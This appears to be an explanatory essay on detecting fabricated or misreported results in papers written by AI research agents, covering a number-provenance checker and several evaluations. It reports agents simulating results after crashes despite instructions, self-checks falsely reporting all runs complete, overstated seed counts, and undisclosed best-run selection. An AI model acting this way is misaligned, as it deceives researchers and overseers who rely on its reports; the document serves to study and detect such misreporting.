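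One paper reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The agent's files contain the value 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scores 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the reported number. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a training setting with a score of 0.11. The program doesn't certify the number, and the annotators also judged that it came from the wrong source.

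The table compares the program with a plain search for the value and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, that was given the same evidence as the annotators.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
| Language model | 95% | 19 (36%) |
| Checker | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |

The checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. The plain search is almost worthless, since it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. For example, the number 438 appears twice in the study's own text, once for failed criteria the judge was confident about and once for criteria on which two judges disagreed. Both may be right, but if somebody had copied one into the wrong sentence, a search for 438 would still find a match.

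The checker certifies only about a quarter of the results in a paper. Annotators traced 80 (63%) of the 126 uncertified results in the labelled sample to the right source, so anyone who treated an uncertified number as wrong would be mistaken more often than not. Many of the missed numbers were in sentences that report several results, where the extra words lower the score. For others, a log line or an entry with a vague name matched better than the correct one.

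On 99 submissions, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, not to how easy the files are to read. They point out that the checker found about half of the traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6-Sol and the other agents.

This argument is doubtful, because about 40% of each paper's labelled sample came from certified numbers, which pushes the measured share towards the same value for every agent. A checker that found only half of the traceable results could hardly certify 63% of an agent's numbers with so few mistakes. The checker probably works better on GPT-5.6-Sol's files, so some of the gap may come from clearer names in them.

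### Research agents in 2025

Earlier studies of machine-learning agents found more invented results, but they tested much weaker models. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data, which is the source of the often-quoted 80% figure. With ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

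The logs show that when a program crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often wrote code to simulate results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

Human reviewers caught some of these cases with plausibility checks. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. A language model with access to the code and logs found more.

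The 2026 checker does not catch simulated results. If a script makes up an accuracy and saves it under the right name, the checker will find a source for the number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that certification shows only where a number came from, not whether the experiment was sound. Someone has to read the script to judge that. A granularity check might catch an accuracy drawn from a random-number generator. But if the agent trained and tested a model on placeholder data, the accuracy is a whole number of correct predictions divided by the test-set size, so it passes.

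Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an earlier system from the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. They ran it on GPT-4o and asked it to make movie recommendations more energy-efficient. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The evaluation doesn't separate invented numbers from misattributed ones, so this count can't be compared directly with the four-in-five figure.

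### Runs that never happened

One of the AI Scientist's experiments was supposed to vary the number of cross-validation folds from two to five, but the code kept it at two throughout. The system also didn't rerun the baseline, and its new method appeared to be better. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the method is designed only to save computing time. However, an estimate from fewer folds can come out higher by chance.

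Newer agents make similar mistakes in less obvious ways. Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four kinds of kernel (a mathematical function, not a GPU program) at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting. The program it wrote to check that all the experiments had finished took its list from that script, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues found such lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 agent records they inspected.

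The simplest false claim of this kind would be to run one seed and report several, but the closest documented cases are milder. One paper in the benchmark claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found papers that reported a single seed's result as the average over several, though the other runs may well have existed.

Arithmetic is better at detecting an agent that reports nine runs as ten than one that reports a single run as ten. The mean of nine AIME runs is a multiple of 1/270, and when printed to one decimal it matches a possible ten-run mean only a third of the time. But a single run's score is always a possible ten-run mean, because all ten runs could have had that score. In that case only the error bar can reveal the exaggeration, and only if it is inconsistent with ten runs. Logs that record each seed separately show the true number of runs in both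 cases.

### Choosing the best run

If an agent trains the same model ten times and reports only the best result, arithmetic can't reveal it, because the score is real, belongs to the right experiment, and is based on the correct number of test questions. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME, so a method that does nothing would appear to gain 7.4 points on average. On MATH-500, where the standard deviation was 0.8, it would appear to gain 1.2 points.

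*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that paper's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who summarize the full report, the agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their own records show they knew about it. Little of the improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

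The selection can also be part of the system's design. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, which both select experiments to report using an internal scoring step that has access to the test results. This step favoured experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation scores were weak. Even if nobody intends it, the effect is similar to training on the test set.

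Both systems also sometimes tested on only part of a dataset without saying so in the paper. A granularity check can detect this. The smaller benchmarks in the study have 1,000 test examples, so a percentage accuracy printed to two decimals should end in 0. A score of 71.33% would be impossible on the full test set but would fit 214 correct answers out of 300.

To measure how much the logs help, Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such flaws in the systems' work. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it was given only the paper, and 74% of the time when it was also given the logs and code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also gives reason to doubt reviews based on the paper alone. It concludes that the automatic reviewer it tested can't be trusted in isolation, and adds a review that takes the agent's files into account.

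Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Beel and colleagues also want abandoned runs included, which matter most for detecting selection. Even explicit requirements may not be enough. The instructions in *Into the Unknown* listed the files each agent had to submit, but 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records. The missing items included training logs for each seed and records of attempted work.
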